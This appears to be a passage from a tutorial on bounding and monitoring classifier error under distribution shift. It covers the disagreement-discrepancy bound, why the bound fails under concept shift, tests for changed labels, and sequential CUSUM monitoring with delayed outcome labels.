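For safety decisions, a cautious upper limit on the error may be more useful than a good average estimate. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) found that earlier estimators usually overestimate accuracy, especially when it is low. Their own method looks for a second classifier, the *critic*, that agrees with the first as much as possible on the source data and disagrees as much as possible on the target data. The critic represents a plausible true labeling of the target data under which the first classifier would do badly.

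Let Δ be the share of target inputs on which the two disagree minus the share of source inputs on which they do. If the critic's Δ is at least as large as that of the true labels, then

target error ≤ source error + Δ + a margin for sampling error.

For example, suppose the classifier's source error is 8%, and the best critic disagrees with it on 5% of source inputs and 25% of target inputs. With 5,000 examples from each domain and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 points, so the target error is at most 8% + 20% + 3.9%, or about 32%.

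Rosenfeld and Garg search for the critic among linear classifiers on the network's features or outputs, partly because earlier work found that a linear classifier on frozen features can be accurate on the target data. Their bound therefore relies on a form of the shared-classifier assumption. The bound almost always held in their experiments on image datasets, and it remained informative even for drops in accuracy as large as 70%.

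The two problems of Ben-David, Luu and colleagues show how the bound can fail. In both, the source-only threshold has a source error of 10%. The critic that predicts 1 everywhere disagrees with this threshold on 30% of the source and all of the target, so the bound on target error is 10% + (100% − 30%) = 80%, apart from sampling error. This is far too cautious for Example 8, where the true target error is 0%. In Example 7 the bound is wrong, since the true target error is 100%. It fails there because no threshold represents the true labels well enough.

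Another weakness is that finding the best critic exactly is computationally intractable, so developers maximise a smoother substitute for Δ. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that existing substitutes are not *Bayes consistent*, meaning that even with unlimited data, the best solution for the substitute may not be the best for Δ. The search may therefore find only a weak critic, which makes the bound too low and the classifier look safer than it is.

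All three methods fail under concept shift for the same reason. In the earlier invented example, a classifier that uses only occupation predicts an income above $50,000 for every manager, which is right for 68% of managers in California and 38% in Puerto Rico. Because managers in both places have identical inputs, the classifier's confidence is the same, other classifiers agree with it equally often, and no critic can disagree with it in one place but not the other. For managers in Puerto Rico, the accuracy estimates would stay at 68%, and the bound would put the error near 32%, when it is actually 62%. An evaluator can use these methods to decide which domains to label first, but a favourable estimate does not justify leaving a domain unlabelled.

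### Testing whether the labels have changed

An evaluator with some target labels can test whether p(y|x) differs between the domains. Lee, Cha and Kim's theorem shows that no such test works without further assumptions, so each practical test relies on an additional assumption.

Evaluators can fit a logistic regression to both domains, with common weights plus a correction for each feature on the target, and test whether all the corrections are zero. This assumes that the log-odds of the label are linear in the features. If they aren't, a change in the inputs alone can cause a false positive. In the parabola example, y = x² in both domains, but the best line has a slope of 1 on the source and 3 on the target, so a test on those slopes would wrongly report concept shift.

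The other common approach is to compare labels among similar inputs. Suppose the classifier assigns a probability between 60% and 80% to 200 source cases and 200 target cases. If 140 of the source cases and 110 of the target cases are positive, the difference of 15 percentage points is about three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. This comparison assumes that cases with similar scores are also similar in other ways that affect the label. If the target cases in this band are of a kind that the classifier already overrated in the source data, the difference comes from a change in the inputs rather than in the labelling rule.

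In this example, most target cases in the band are still positive, so the classifier may not need replacing. Comparing the three classifiers is a more direct way to check whether it does. Tests for concept shift are more useful for finding which inputs cause a large gap.

### Monitoring with delayed labels

A domain can change after the evaluation, so the developer has to keep labelling a random sample of cases from deployment. Testing the accuracy every week at the usual 5% level will produce too many false alarms. With 52 independent tests a year, the chance of at least one is 93% if nothing changes.

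A *sequential test* lets the developer check the results after every label. Suppose an error rate of 10% is acceptable and 20% is not. The developer starts with a score of 1, doubles it after every error and multiplies it by 8/9 after every correct answer. As long as the error rate is at most 10%, the score does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the error rate is 20%, the score typically reaches 20 after about 70 labels.

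This test is slow to detect a late change. After 500 labels at a 5% error rate, the score is so close to zero that it would take hundreds of labels at a 20% error rate to bring it back up. The usual remedy, called CUSUM, is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With resets, false alarms will eventually happen, so the developer raises the alarm level. At a level of 1,000, false alarms are at least 1,000 labels apart on average, and the test needs roughly 150 labels to detect a rise to 20%.

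Delayed labels make failures take longer to detect. The Veterans Health Administration's model predicts events within 90 days, so at 100 labels a week, the developer would learn of a failure about 14 weeks after it began, including 13 weeks of waiting for the first outcomes. The developer can check the inputs, the number of alerts and estimated accuracy immediately, and a sudden change in any of them is a good reason to inspect some cases by hand.

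The delay can also bias the labels. A hospitalisation on day 10 is known that day, but a patient cannot be recorded as staying well until day 90. If the monitor counted outcomes as they arrived, the first results for each group of patients would all be hospitalisations or deaths, and the model would seem to predict far too few of them. The developer should therefore count a group only when its 90 days are over. The sample must also include cases that the classifier did not flag, because any cases it missed will be among them.
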